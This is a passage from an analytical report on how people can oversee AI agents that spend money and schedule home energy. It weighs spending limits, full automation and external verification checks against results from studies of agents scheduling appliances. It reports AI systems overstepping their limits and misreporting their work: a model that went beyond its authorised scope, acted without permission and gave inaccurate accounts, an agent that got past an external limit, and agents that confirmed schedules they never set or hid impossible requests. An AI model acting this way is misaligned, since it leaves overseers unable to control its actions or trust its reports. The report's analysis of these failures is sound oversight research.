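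Limits also miss circumstances that arise after the owner sets them, such as the sick relative and the failing supplier in the earlier examples. People who favour enforced limits can reply that rules should state what the agent may do, so that any new kind of action is blocked by default. AP2 takes this approach by requiring a shop or wallet to treat any limit it doesn't recognise as violated. Short expiry dates help when circumstances change, because the owner has to review the limits when they expire. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

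These replies only partly answer the objection. A strict list of permitted actions blocks unfamiliar suppliers, but not a familiar one that has got into trouble. Stricter limits also produce more requests for approval, which brings back the problem of unread requests that the limits were supposed to solve. Approval handles a troubled supplier better than limits do only if the approver knows about the trouble and connects it with the request. The cap on the worst loss matters most in such cases because it limits the damage from an error even when nobody foresaw how it would happen.

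### Many small permitted actions

An agent can also do harm without breaking any limit on a single action. A rule that allows one grocery payment of up to £80 a week permits £4,160 a year. If the agent always spends the maximum, the household may not notice for months. AP2 lets users set a total budget as well as a limit on how often the agent can pay, and the software must add each payment to a running total before it allows the next. Researchers have also put budget caps on ordering agents in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain.

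The total an agent can spend may also rise when a payee is added, even if nobody changes an individual limit. Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee on an agent's list a separate budget. If three payees have £200 a week each, adding a fourth raises the possible total from £600 to £800. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also caps the combined amount or number of payments.

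A spending limit in one app still won't count what the household's other agents spend. The limit works better on the bank account that all the payments pass through. A separate account with £300 in it and no overdraft is a cruder way to do the same thing. The problem is harder when different people's agents take the small actions, as with the ten thousand dishwashers that start in the same quarter-hour of cheap electricity, because the limit then has to apply to the whole local network.

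### Models that exceed their scope

This approach would fail if agents could ignore their limits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mint, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that OpenAI's evaluations found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. The press reports give no failure rates, so this case can't be used to set a value of p for a household's agent.

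Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. A persistent agent treats a refused payment as an obstacle, and its training has encouraged it to look for another way to pay.

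More explicit instructions may not be enough either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes went beyond its scope after being told explicitly what the scope was, and sometimes after reasoning that the action was out of scope. The institute noted that the model could have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation.

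This evidence favours limits outside the model, because a bank can reject every payment above £100 whatever the model does. AP2's designers apply the same reasoning. They treat every agent as a potential attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message gives an agent hidden instructions. Human approval also needs software outside the model to enforce it, because an agent that decides for itself when to ask can carry on without permission. Signed receipts from the shop and the payment processor give an observer a record that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

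Limits enforced outside the model can still have gaps. The agent in OpenAI's September incident, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got past such a limit. A household leaves a more ordinary gap if it puts a £200 cap on one card but also gives the agent the password to its bank account. The cap limits total spending only if every other account and tool the agent can use is also restricted, and the agent cannot change any of those restrictions.

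## The case for full automation of routine decisions

Much of an agent's work is routine, such as heating a tank of water while electricity is cheap or reordering a product that sells steadily. Proponents of full automation argue that people should choose the agent's goal, leave these decisions to it, and judge it by its results over months, such as the electricity bill, the cost of stock or the interest earned on savings.

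In the Harvard Business Review article *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that conventional automation "has a ceiling" because people still write the rules and coordinate between departments. They say a team of agents could forecast demand, place orders and adapt when conditions change, while managers redesign the network or work on relations with suppliers. They conclude that "the age of autonomous supply chains is at hand".

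They would keep some limits. Their agents did better with a fixed budget, which stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing a huge order. Under full automation, such an agent orders what the budget allows and continues working, whereas on the enforced-limits view it might ask a manager for an exception.

Virtual power plants use software to control many home devices together so that they serve the grid as a power station would. Everyday Electric (2026), formerly Renew Home, claims 6 gigawatts of flexible capacity across millions of homes. Jeff Gleeson, chief product officer of Renew Home, told the newsletter Supercool that taking part should be so easy for homeowners that "ideally, they don't even have to think about it". Renew Home also promised households that they would save energy "all while staying in control". Both can be true if control means joining the scheme, leaving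 it, and overriding it when the house gets too warm, which is closer to an observer's role than an approver's.

### Volume and delay

Suppose a supermarket chain has 200 shops, each with 10,000 products, and decides every day how much of each to reorder. That makes two million decisions a day. Checking each one for five seconds would take nearly 2,800 hours, or about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. Nobody would pay for this, and five seconds is hardly enough time to notice a mistake.

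A home involves fewer decisions, but they are also worth less. If a car charger, a battery, a water heater and a heating system each get a new setting every 15 minutes, they need 384 settings a day, most of them worth pennies.

This rules out having people approve every action, but they can still oversee the agent in other ways. A household can approve one plan for the day. The supermarket could have four people check a random 1% of its orders, which is enough to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, though most individual errors would still get through. It could also have people check only the largest orders.

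How quickly a decision must be made varies widely. Seth Frader-Thompson runs EnergyHub, which manages more than 2.5 million devices for over 170 utilities, according to Edo and EnergyHub (2026). In an interview summarised in This Week in Energy's *Let's Dig a Little Deeper into Virtual Power Plants (VPPs)*, he complained that some partners take 15 minutes to adjust their devices when the grid needs it done in one minute. No operator can ask thousands of households for permission that quickly. In freight, as in the strike example, an answer may remain useful for a few hours.

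A week's delay in moving savings costs little, but people can put the decision off for years. Someone who keeps £10,000 at 1% when 4% is available loses about £6 a week, which is easy to ignore, but about £1,500 over five years. The £300 billion that Mills found in low-interest accounts suggests that this is common. An agent that needs approval to move the money may not solve the problem, because the owner can put off approving the move too.

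In all these cases, though, the owner can often consent in advance, for example by agreeing once that the grid operator may pause the water heater for up to an hour. The harm from delay is a good reason to settle the rules early, but it is a reason to remove people from the decisions altogether only if they can't say beforehand what they would accept.

### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, expects businesses to embrace autonomy, partly because agents can respond to disruptions in real time. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2031, 60% of supply-chain disruptions would be resolved without human intervention. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that 60% of companies using supply-chain software would have adopted agentic features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. In May, Gartner (2026) reported that eight in ten of the 469 chief executives and senior leaders it surveyed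 expected "autonomous business" to become the dominant form of business by 2030.

Gartner has an interest in these forecasts because it describes itself as a partner to both executives and technology providers. The March announcement gives no calculation for its 60% figure, and the survey of executives mainly shows what they expect. Earlier software agents for supply chains caught on more slowly than hoped. *Towards Autonomous Supply Chains* (2024) reports that industrial adoption was still relatively low after nearly three decades of development.

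Gartner's advice is more cautious than its headlines. In the March announcement, it advises companies to fully automate only low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and the data often isn't available, and to use AI to support human judgement in higher-stakes decisions. Gartner (2025) similarly advised planners to fully automate only tasks where a person adds little. Even if companies adopt agents as quickly as Gartner expects, that won't show that the agents decide well.

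### How people manage stock

There is better evidence that people decide badly, and much of it is older than language models. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in final form in 1989) analysed people playing the Beer Game, in which four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players may not confer, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and beer takes at least three weeks to arrive.

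Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week five until the game ends. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so a rise of four cases in the shop became a rise of 28 at the factory. Players first ran out of beer, then ended up with far too much.

The players' costs averaged ten times Sterman's benchmark, which was the lowest cost a simple ordering rule could achieve with the same information. He used this benchmark because the true optimum was too complicated to calculate. The optimum can't cost more than the benchmark, so the players' costs averaged at least ten times the optimum.

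The 44 players in the study included MIT students and company executives. Sterman had records from 48 games but kept only the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors, which slightly biased the sample toward people who understood the game best.

To find out what went wrong, he fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected sales + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of any shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account, so a player with β = 0 ignores each order until it arrives. The average β was 0.34, and only five players had a β above two-thirds.

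Suppose a player is 30 cases short and orders 65% of the perceived shortfall each week (α = 0.65). If the player ignores orders already placed (β = 0), he or she orders about 20 extra cases in each of the three weeks before anything arrives, almost 60 in total. If the player counts those orders fully (β = 1), the extra orders are about 20, 7 and 2, which nearly fill the gap. Sterman compares the first player to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet. One factory manager in the study had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. The manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock and almost no demand for them.

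Sterman suggests that players ignored the beer they had already ordered because it was less noticeable than stock and didn't directly cost them anything. They also learned little from the results, because they blamed the customers. Afterwards, most players guessed that demand had climbed to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many thought better forecasts would help, but even with a perfect forecast, players who ignore what is already on order can still order too much.

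In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) later told every player how likely different levels of demand were, but the swings in orders still grew up the supply chain.

Real managers have more time and information than Sterman's players, and he doesn't think they forget what they have ordered. He suspects the problem is more common across a whole industry, where each firm sees its own orders but not its competitors'. An agent working for one firm usually wouldn't see competitors' orders either.

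### How people save

A common mistake with pensions is not deciding at all. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up and choose how much to save and where to invest it. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. By default, they saved 3% of their pay in a money market fund, a low-risk investment similar to a savings account, but they could change the amount or the fund at any time.

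Among employees with three to fifteen months of service, participation was 37% before the change and 86% after it. The gain was largest among people who had been least likely to join. Participation rose from 13% to 80% in the lowest pay group, and from 22% to 81% among black employees.

Madrian and Shea also tested whether a second change, which let people join without waiting a year, had caused the improvement. It seemed to make little difference. Savers had much the same choices as before, so most of the improvement came from no longer requiring them to act.

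This is strong evidence for the full-automation view, at least where people would otherwise do nothing. But the same study also shows the danger, since 61% of all employees hired under automatic enrolment were still saving exactly 3% in the money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice from the company.

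The 3% default was a poor one for many of them. Once employees had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar they saved, on savings of up to 6% of pay. Somebody earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% therefore received $600 a year from the company instead of the $1,200 available at 6%. The average contribution rate among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4%, only partly because reluctant savers had joined. About 12% of new employees seem to have saved at 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate.

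Average contributions, counting employees who saved nothing and ignoring differences in salary, still rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. The gain might not last, because employees who have to sign up tend to do so eventually, and to contribute at higher rates. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the published paper as saying that simulations in an earlier version suggested automatic enrolment could reduce total savings after only a few years. *For Better or For Worse*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, found the same pattern at three firms, where participation exceeded 85% but savers tended to stay at a low default rate.

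A savings agent could do better than a single default by choosing a rate for each person. But if it chose badly, the same inertia that makes it useful would keep people from correcting it. These employees were free to override the company's choice, but most never did. So whoever sets the agent's initial goals and limits may be making a lasting decision for most of its users.

### Is the agent better than the alternative?

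Human error does expose a gap in the earlier test, which weighed the average loss a review prevents (p × d × L) against its cost (c). The test assumed that a reviewer never spoils a good decision. If r is the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct action, and M is the average loss when this happens, asking is worthwhile only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × r × M

In the bulk order example, a review costs £10 and prevents an average loss of £120, a net saving of £110. But if the buyer also rejects one good order in ten, and each rejection loses £1,500 in sales, those mistakes cost about £147 per order. The shop would then do better to let the agent order alone. People may reject good advice from software more or less often than this, but the rate is unlikely to be zero.

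Still, showing that an agent makes fewer errors than people requires comparing them on the same decisions, not just showing that people often err. Long and colleagues made this comparison in the Beer Game. Their best team of agents cut costs by up to 67% compared with student teams, although some older models did far worse than the students.

An agent's errors may also be larger. Suppose a buyer makes a £100 mistake on one order in ten, and an agent makes a £5,000 mistake on one order in two hundred. The agent makes mistakes a twentieth as often, but they cost an average of £25 per order, compared with £10 for the buyer's. This is plausible, since *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with low average costs could still have occasional very expensive runs.

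Fixed rules can also automate routine decisions without an agent. When Sterman replaced his players with formulas fitted to their own ordering habits, mistakes included, costs fell by about 5% because the formulas were more consistent. His tenfold benchmark came from the same formula with better settings, though he found them by searching for what worked best against this particular pattern of demand. In the best version, α and β are both one, so each order fills the whole gap after counting everything already on its way. Long and colleagues noticed that newer models often used a similar rule, called "order-up-to", which a spreadsheet can apply without a language model. The pension plan didn't use a language model either. The evidence therefore supports automating these decisions more clearly than it supports giving them to agents, whose advantage has to come from situations that fixed rules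 handle badly.

Judging a system by its results also means deciding whose results count. Frader-Thompson likes a standard called the Huels Test, named after a former EnergyHub data scientist. A virtual power plant passes if the grid operator could not distinguish it from a conventional power station. This is a demanding test of service to the grid, but a fleet of thermostats could pass it while some homes were uncomfortably hot. To judge how well the system serves residents, somebody would also need to record indoor temperatures, bills and overrides, and look at the worst-affected homes as well as the average.

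## Do agents keep to a household's limits when they schedule its energy?

Households can already buy energy agents built on language models, though the companies selling them mostly make the agents ask before acting. Enphase Energy (2026), an American maker of solar and battery equipment, released an assistant in its app in August. It answers questions about the home's energy use and can change how the battery runs or how the car charges. Enphase says every change needs the homeowner's explicit confirmation and must pass an internal check.

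Sigenergy (2026), a battery and charger company based in Shanghai, announced a similar product called SigenAgent in June. The owner states a goal such as lower bills, and the part that plans the household's energy acts "only after the user confirms". Sigenergy also describes the product as working autonomously around the clock, so a single confirmation may cover a whole strategy rather than each change to the battery. The announcement doesn't mention a language model. Zendure, another supplier of home energy systems, intends its new agent to coordinate all of a home's energy and increasingly carry out its decisions on its own, according to Solarserver's *Zendure* (2026).

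Ordinary optimisers already schedule household energy without asking first. The British supplier Octopus Energy (2026) says its smart tariffs, some of which include automated car charging or heating, have helped one million customers cut their bills. During a heatwave this summer, the company expected customers on these tariffs to help the grid without changing their behaviour (Octopus Energy, 2026). Its home batteries charge when electricity is cheap and discharge when it is expensive (Renewable Heating Hub, *Octopus Energy Launches Its Own Home Battery Range*).

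Suppliers' own figures provide little evidence of whether agents are reliable. Sigenergy reports that average bills fell by about 70% across some 2,500 Swedish sites, and credits "AI dispatch". It doesn't say what it compared those bills with, and much of the saving could have come simply from having a battery. Neither company reports how often its agent missed a deadline or exceeded a limit.

Some of these failures matter much more than others. A badly timed dishwasher adds pennies to the bill, but an uncharged car can make someone miss a day's work. Running too many appliances at once can trip the supply, which also cuts power to the freezer, the internet connection and any medical equipment. The worst case is a home that gets too cold or too hot for somebody frail, who may not be able to correct it. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector* makes a general commitment to responsible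 use of AI, especially for people who may be vulnerable.

### A good week on price

The most detailed test of household limits comes from Jonah and colleagues, who gave five language models the same tools and the same three jobs to schedule: a two-hour wash, a 90-minute dishwasher cycle and a six-hour car charge. The researchers carried out more than 1,100 runs using real British prices from 12 days between April and June 2026. An exact optimiser calculated the cheapest valid plan for each day.

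The way a model issued its commands made a large difference. In one version, the model filled in a structured form with the name of a tool and its inputs, a method called native function calling. In the other, the model wrote free text and ordinary code extracted the command. With native function calling, four of the five models scheduled every appliance, and the fifth scheduled 97% of them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheapest plan every time with this method, but GPT-4o-mini found it in only 31% of runs with free text.

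Free text also led to a more misleading failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed to schedule a single appliance, and in 89% of those failures it wrote a fluent confirmation without calling any tool. The household would have thought the washing machine was set unless an app showed them the machine's actual settings.

This helps explain why only one of the three models that El Makroum and colleagues tested, also with free-text commands, could reliably schedule all three appliances together. Qwen-3 32B succeeded in one run out of five, but the same model succeeded every time with structured forms in Jonah and colleagues' tests. So at least part of the failure came from the software around the model. El Makroum and colleagues did all 75 runs on one day, when the cheapest hours for charging ended well before the car's deadline, so their results don't show whether an agent would pay more to meet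 a deadline.

Jonah and colleagues then had the three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Claude, plan seven consecutive days, one evening at a time. A timer that started at midnight would have cost the household £51.27 for the week, and the optimiser's plan cost £24.10. The agents' plans cost between £24.63 and £25.00. The researchers measured the share of the available savings that each agent captured:

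(timer − agent) ÷ (timer − optimiser)

For the most expensive agent this is (51.27 − 25.00) ÷ (51.27 − 24.10), or 96.7%. For the cheapest it is 98.0%.

These are excellent results for the agents, but a simpler optimiser that used only prices and ignored the home's solar panels brought the cost to £24.62, a penny less than the best agent. Jonah and colleagues also warn against estimating an annual saving from one week's results, because prices and sunshine change with the seasons.

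Results on some days were much worse than the averages. Even with structured forms, Qwen-3's worst plan cost 123% more than the cheapest one, and most of its errors came on days with volatile or negative prices. But if the cheapest plan for a day costs £3, an error of that size adds less than £4. On price alone, a household could reasonably let any of these agents act without asking.

### When the cheapest plan breaks a limit

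Most of the 12 days gave the models no reason to break a limit, so Jonah and colleagues wrote 13 harder situations. In some, the cheapest plan missed a deadline or used too much power at once. Others involved an irregular calendar, an impossible request, an instruction that contradicted the calendar, or a price tool that failed on the first attempt. Each model faced each situation six times. In three of those runs, its instructions also said that limits come before cost and that it must report impossible requests.

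| Model | Cheapest plan found on ordinary days | Correct in the 13 hard situations | Kept to the power cap | Reported impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 72% | 100% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% | 58% | 25% |

The researchers chose these situations to be difficult, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an agent would break a limit every other night. Each model's 78 runs also amount to fewer than 78 independent tests. The researchers used a setting that minimises randomness, so a model that failed once often failed in the same way on the repeats.

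The power cap shows why a model can be excellent on price and still break a limit. In two of the situations, the three appliances together could draw no more than 9 kilowatts at any moment. The car draws 7.4 kilowatts, the washing machine 2.0 and the dishwasher 1.8, which gives these totals for each pair:

- car and washing machine: 9.4 kilowatts, over the cap;
- car and dishwasher: 9.2 kilowatts, over the cap;
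- washing machine and dishwasher: 3.8 kilowatts, within the cap.

The washing machine and dishwasher can therefore run together, but neither can run during the car's six hours of charging. But all three jobs are cheapest at the same time. On the October night described earlier, the cheapest plan in El Makroum and colleagues' study ran all three at once, which would have drawn 11.2 kilowatts. Under a 9-kilowatt cap, the agent should usually give the cheap hours to the car, which uses 44.4 kilowatt-hours. Running the other two before or after it adds little to the bill because they use only 6.7 kilowatt-hours between them.

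GPT-4o-mini broke the cap in every run, with or without the extra instructions. It probably found the cheapest hours for each appliance separately and never added up the loads. Across these and other situations, its invalid plans appeared to cost 153% less on average than the best valid plan. (A saving of more than 100% is possible when prices go negative and the household is paid to use electricity.) Anyone who compared the models on cost alone would have preferred GPT-4o-mini, even though it overloaded the supply. Jonah and colleagues had fixed a rule in advance for choosing one model for further tests. The rule covered cost, deadlines and impossible requests but not the power cap, and it selected GPT-4o-mini.

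Even a model that passed these tests could have tripped the supply in a real home, because the cap covered only the three appliances that the agent controlled. An oven or an electric shower could have pushed the total over the limit. A safer cap would leave room for other appliances or use live readings from the electricity meter.

Some agents don't report that a request is impossible. If it is midnight and the owner has to leave at 05:00, the car can't get six hours of charging. In 7 of 12 such runs, Qwen-3 committed a schedule as if it met the request instead of reporting the problem. Llama did so in 6, and Claude and Gemini never did. The car would have been short of charge either way, but an owner who knew could have accepted a partial charge, found a charger on the way or arranged a lift.

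All of Claude's failures came from one situation, in which the car had to be ready by 06:30 with no time to spare. Both Claude and Gemini stated the deadline correctly in their explanations but started the charge half an hour too late. The owner would have lost 3.7 of the 44.4 kilowatt-hours, which hardly matters on most days. But Qwen-3, without the extra instructions, scheduled the same charge about ten hours late. In each case, only the start time sent to the charger reliably showed what would happen. Approval requests should take their times directly from the scheduler, because an owner who read "ready by 06:30" could have approved a late plan.

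The conflict between the user's request and the calendar is harder to judge. The user asked for overnight charging, but the calendar showed a departure at 05:30. Jonah and colleagues counted the calendar as correct, so GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3, which followed the user's request every time, scored zero. But calendars are often out of date, and the owner might have cancelled the trip. A person would have asked the user, but the agents had no tool for doing that.

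Extra instructions helped some models but not all. GPT-4o-mini went from reporting half of the impossible requests to reporting all of them once it was instructed to. Llama got worse with the extra instructions, recovering from only a third of the price tool's failures, down from all of them.

Instructions to ask the user first have the same weakness. In *Multi-Agent Home Energy Management Assistant*, Jung (2026) tested an agent called HEMA in 105 conversations with users simulated by a language model. HEMA achieved the user's goal in 98.1% of them, and it always gathered information before changing a device. Its instructions also required the user's confirmation before any significant change, but on average it confirmed only 86.8% of its actions. Some of the unconfirmed actions may have been too minor to need confirmation. Even so, a company that promises confirmation should make the device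 reject any command the user hasn't confirmed.

### A check that fails closed

*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, published in August 2026, describes in detail the kind of independent check that Jonah and colleagues want. The system plans a day's energy use for a home with the same three appliances and a heat pump that can heat or cool. The model proposes a start time for each appliance and a power level for the heat pump in each of the day's 96 quarter-hours, and code then checks this plan.

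1. It rejects a plan that is incomplete or in the wrong format.
2. It works out from each start time when the appliance would run, and confirms that the cycle is unbroken and falls within the permitted hours.
3. It confirms that the heat pump's power always stays between 0 and 12 kilowatts.
4. It predicts the indoor temperature for each quarter-hour, which must stay between 22 and 24 degrees from 09:00 to 18:00.
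5. It adds up the power of all the devices, which may never exceed 12 kilowatts.
6. If the plan passes, the code repeats the checks on exactly the same plan and then releases it.
7. If the plan fails, the code returns the faults to the model, which tries again. After six failed rounds the code rejects the request, and no plan reaches the devices.

The fourth step is the hardest for a language model. When the heat pump is cooling, the code predicts the next temperature with this formula:

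next temperature = 0.6431 × current temperature − 0.00595 × outdoor temperature − 0.22995 × heat-pump kilowatts + 9.72241

Suppose it is 23 degrees inside and 33 outside. With 1 kilowatt of cooling, the formula predicts 24.09 degrees, so the plan fails. With 2 kilowatts, it predicts 23.86, and the plan passes for this quarter-hour. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so one bad power level can spoil the temperatures for the rest of the afternoon.

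The researchers tested six sizes of Qwen 3.5, a family of models that can run on local hardware. When asked to schedule the heat pump alone, no model produced a valid plan in any of the 108 runs where one existed, and ordinary code had to repair every plan. In the first whole-home tests, none of the 54 proposals passed every check. At that stage, the code reported only the first fault it found, so the model had to fix the plan one quarter-hour at a time. This is a poor way to repair a plan because each temperature depends on the one before it.

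The researchers then changed the feedback so that the code gave the model a full set of heat-pump settings from 08:00 to 17:45, reduced where the other appliances needed the power. The code also named any appliances that conflicted and asked for a complete new plan. With this help, all six runs ended in a valid plan, after two rounds for one model and three for the other.

The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the researchers reran only the two largest models and gave them more time and more rounds than before. Each model produced the same plan in all three of its runs, so the six successes represent only two different plans. The feedback also included settings for the heat pump, so ordinary code seems to have handled much of the difficult part of the scheduling. The stronger result is that the code rejected every invalid plan in both tests.

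A valid plan can still cost much more than necessary. The cheapest plan cost 1,343 yen. One model's plan cost 1,593 yen, or 18.6% more, and the other's cost 2,522 yen, or 87.8% more. The more expensive plan used one and a half times as much electricity as the cheapest and didn't start charging the car until 18:00. In the tests of single appliances, the car had to finish charging by 08:00, but the whole-home check evidently had no such deadline, because it accepted a charge that ended at midnight. A household could reject overpriced plans by adding a cost limit, such as 10% above the optimiser's price.

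The check also depends on how accurately its formula describes the house. When the researchers changed the formula's heat-pump coefficient by 10% or the starting temperature by 2 degrees, some of the approved plans no longer kept the home within the limits. The published cooling formula also has a minus sign in front of the outdoor temperature, so each ten-degree rise outside wrongly lowers the predicted indoor temperature by about six-hundredths of a degree.

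For somebody frail, a more serious problem is that the check rejects any plan that uses the heat pump in the evening, because it assumes that comfort matters only from 09:00 to 18:00. The test day was 1 August in Osaka. An older person at home on a hot August evening would get no cooling, even though the check was working as designed. Somebody has to choose limits that suit the people who live in the house.

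Heating also needs a fallback in case the code rejects every plan on a cold night. The ordinary thermostat is the natural choice, and it should keep working whether or not the agent produces a valid plan.

### Why not use the optimiser alone?

In the whole-home test, a standard optimiser found the cheapest plan in about a twentieth of a second. The two language models took 34 and 85 seconds on average and produced worse plans, so it is unclear why a home needs a language model at all.

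*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* argues that the optimiser and the language model do different jobs. The optimiser finds the best plan or reports that none exists. The language model interprets the household's request, revises a plan when something is wrong, and explains why the system rejected a plan. A later version could let the model use the optimiser as a tool, with the same check on the result. El Makroum and colleagues similarly recommend an optimiser where a household needs a guaranteed best plan or very fast control, or doesn't mind filling in settings. They recommend an agent where people's preferences are hard to express as numbers.

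This is a good argument for using a language model, but not for letting it choose the schedule. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a stricter division of labour. The model interprets the request and calls a trusted solver, the solver does the calculation, and the result is shown only if it passes a separate check. In a test on data from real car-charging sessions, a language model working alone left between 7.5 and 9.5 times as much of the drivers' requested energy undelivered as the agent with the solver, which matched the best possible schedule.

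With an optimiser and a check in place, the main remaining risk is that the model misunderstands the request. Suppose the owner says she has to leave at half past six and the model records 07:30. The optimiser will find the cheapest plan that finishes by 07:30, the plan will pass the check, and the car will be ready too late. This kind of error may be common. El Makroum and colleagues describe an earlier system by Michelon and colleagues, in which a language model extracted an optimiser's settings from a conversation and got 88% of them right. At that rate, if errors were independent, a request with three settings would be entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time.

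The best time to check with the owner is therefore after the model has interpreted her request and before the optimiser starts. Only she knows what she meant, and a short message such as "Car full by 07:30 tomorrow" lets her catch the mistake in a second or two. Asking her to approve the finished schedule is less useful, because she can't easily tell whether 00:45 is a good time to start charging. Standing limits, such as the power cap, need confirming only once. By the earlier test of when an agent should ask, such a brief check is worthwhile when someone needs the car for work.

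*EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its agent learns the household's preferences from a four-question form and past feedback, and gets candidate plans from conventional optimisers. A separate check rejects unsafe plans, and household members can accept, change or refuse the rest. If they refuse, the home goes back to its ordinary controls. In simulated homes in Tianjin and Berlin, households accepted this agent's plans more often than those of HEMA or three conventional controllers.

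### What tests in real homes would need to show

The households that accepted those plans were also simulated, with a language model playing their members. The researchers compared its answers with 584 judgements from people acting the same roles, and the simulated acceptance rates were off by 5.3 percentage points on average. This is useful evidence about what people think they would accept, but none of them had to live with a plan's effects, such as a warm bedroom or a half-charged car.

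None of these studies tested an agent in an occupied home. Jonah and colleagues used stored prices and a single imaginary household with three appliances, and left out heating, cooling and batteries. HEMA controlled simulated devices. Sawada and colleagues came closest to a field trial, using an agent to control heating and cooling in working offices. El Makroum and colleagues report that this agent cut energy use by 48% and improved comfort by 26%. Offices differ from homes, though, because they have staff who notice when something is wrong and nobody sleeps in them.

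Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best in the hard situations, was among the most recent that Jonah and colleagues tested. But suppliers have a financial reason to choose small models. Each successful three-appliance schedule cost about 0.13 cents with GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 cents with Claude. A company that schedules a million homes every night would pay roughly $500,000 a year with GPT-4o-mini and $18 million with Claude. Enphase already sends simple requests to faster models and saves deeper reasoning for complicated ones. A request to run three appliances overnight sounds simple, but requests of this kind led GPT-4o-mini to break the power cap.

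A useful trial would count missed deadlines, tripped supplies, overrides and hours outside the chosen temperature range, and it would report results for the worst homes as well as the average. Even 100 homes going a month without a broken limit, or about 3,000 nights, would be enough to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one night in a thousand, assuming that failures are independent. But if all the homes use the same model, a month of mild weather and ordinary prices could fail to reveal a mistake that would affect them all on the first very cold night.

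Heating and cooling therefore need the longest trials, including a winter and a summer, but they have had the least testing so far. Someone caring for a frail relative can set a minimum and a maximum temperature on the thermostat itself, where the agent can't change them. The limits will hold even if the agent misreads a request or the formula describes the house inaccurately.

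## Who controls the home when thousands of homes are switched together?

A minimum temperature on the thermostat protects a household from its own agent, but other people may also be able to change that setting. A home that joins a virtual power plant gives some control of its thermostat, battery or car charger to an aggregator, a company that runs many homes' devices together to help the grid. Even if the aggregator's software doesn't include a language model, it controls devices in people's homes without asking each time, so it raises the same question about human authority as an agent does, for thousands of homes at once.

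### From the grid operator's request to the thermostat

Suppose the grid operator expects an electricity shortage between 17:00 and 20:00 on a hot day. A typical "event", as the industry calls it, runs as follows.

1. The grid operator or the local utility asks for a cut in demand. An aggregator that has promised this capacity can refuse only as far as its contract allows.
2. The aggregator chooses the homes. Residents have no say at this stage, though they usually get a notice. Under EnergyHub's terms for one utility's programme, the utility may start an event without notice in an emergency.
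3. A server sends the command. For Nest thermostats, Google's agreement says that the utility notifies Google, whose servers then change the target temperature in the home. A battery would get a command to discharge, and a car charger a command to slow down or pause.
4. The device carries out the command if it is online and its own settings allow it.
5. The resident can cancel by turning the thermostat or using the app, but Google warns that this may cost them the reward.

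The household therefore has two chances to refuse, once when it joins and again when an event is announced or under way.

Companies now plan to use this arrangement on a much larger scale. In late June 2026, the home battery suppliers Sunrun and Tesla and the thermostat company Renew Home (now Everyday Electric) announced a national programme of virtual power plants. The partners claim they can free up 16 gigawatts with devices already in people's homes. In Arizona they count 360,000 batteries and climate-control devices that could free up 572 megawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, 16 gigawatts would take about ten million devices.

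How much of this potential is realised depends on how many households join and how many override the switching. *No home left behind* (Glandt, 2026) puts enrolment in such programmes at around 10%, although roughly 80% of customers say they want help managing their energy. Glandt works for Uplight, which sells software to utilities.

The 16 gigawatts are intended for data centres, which may change what households are agreeing to. Utilities have mostly called on homes in emergencies, but a data centre that relies on them for capacity may need them more often. Somebody who agreed to a warmer house to prevent a blackout hasn't necessarily agreed to one so that a data centre can open sooner.

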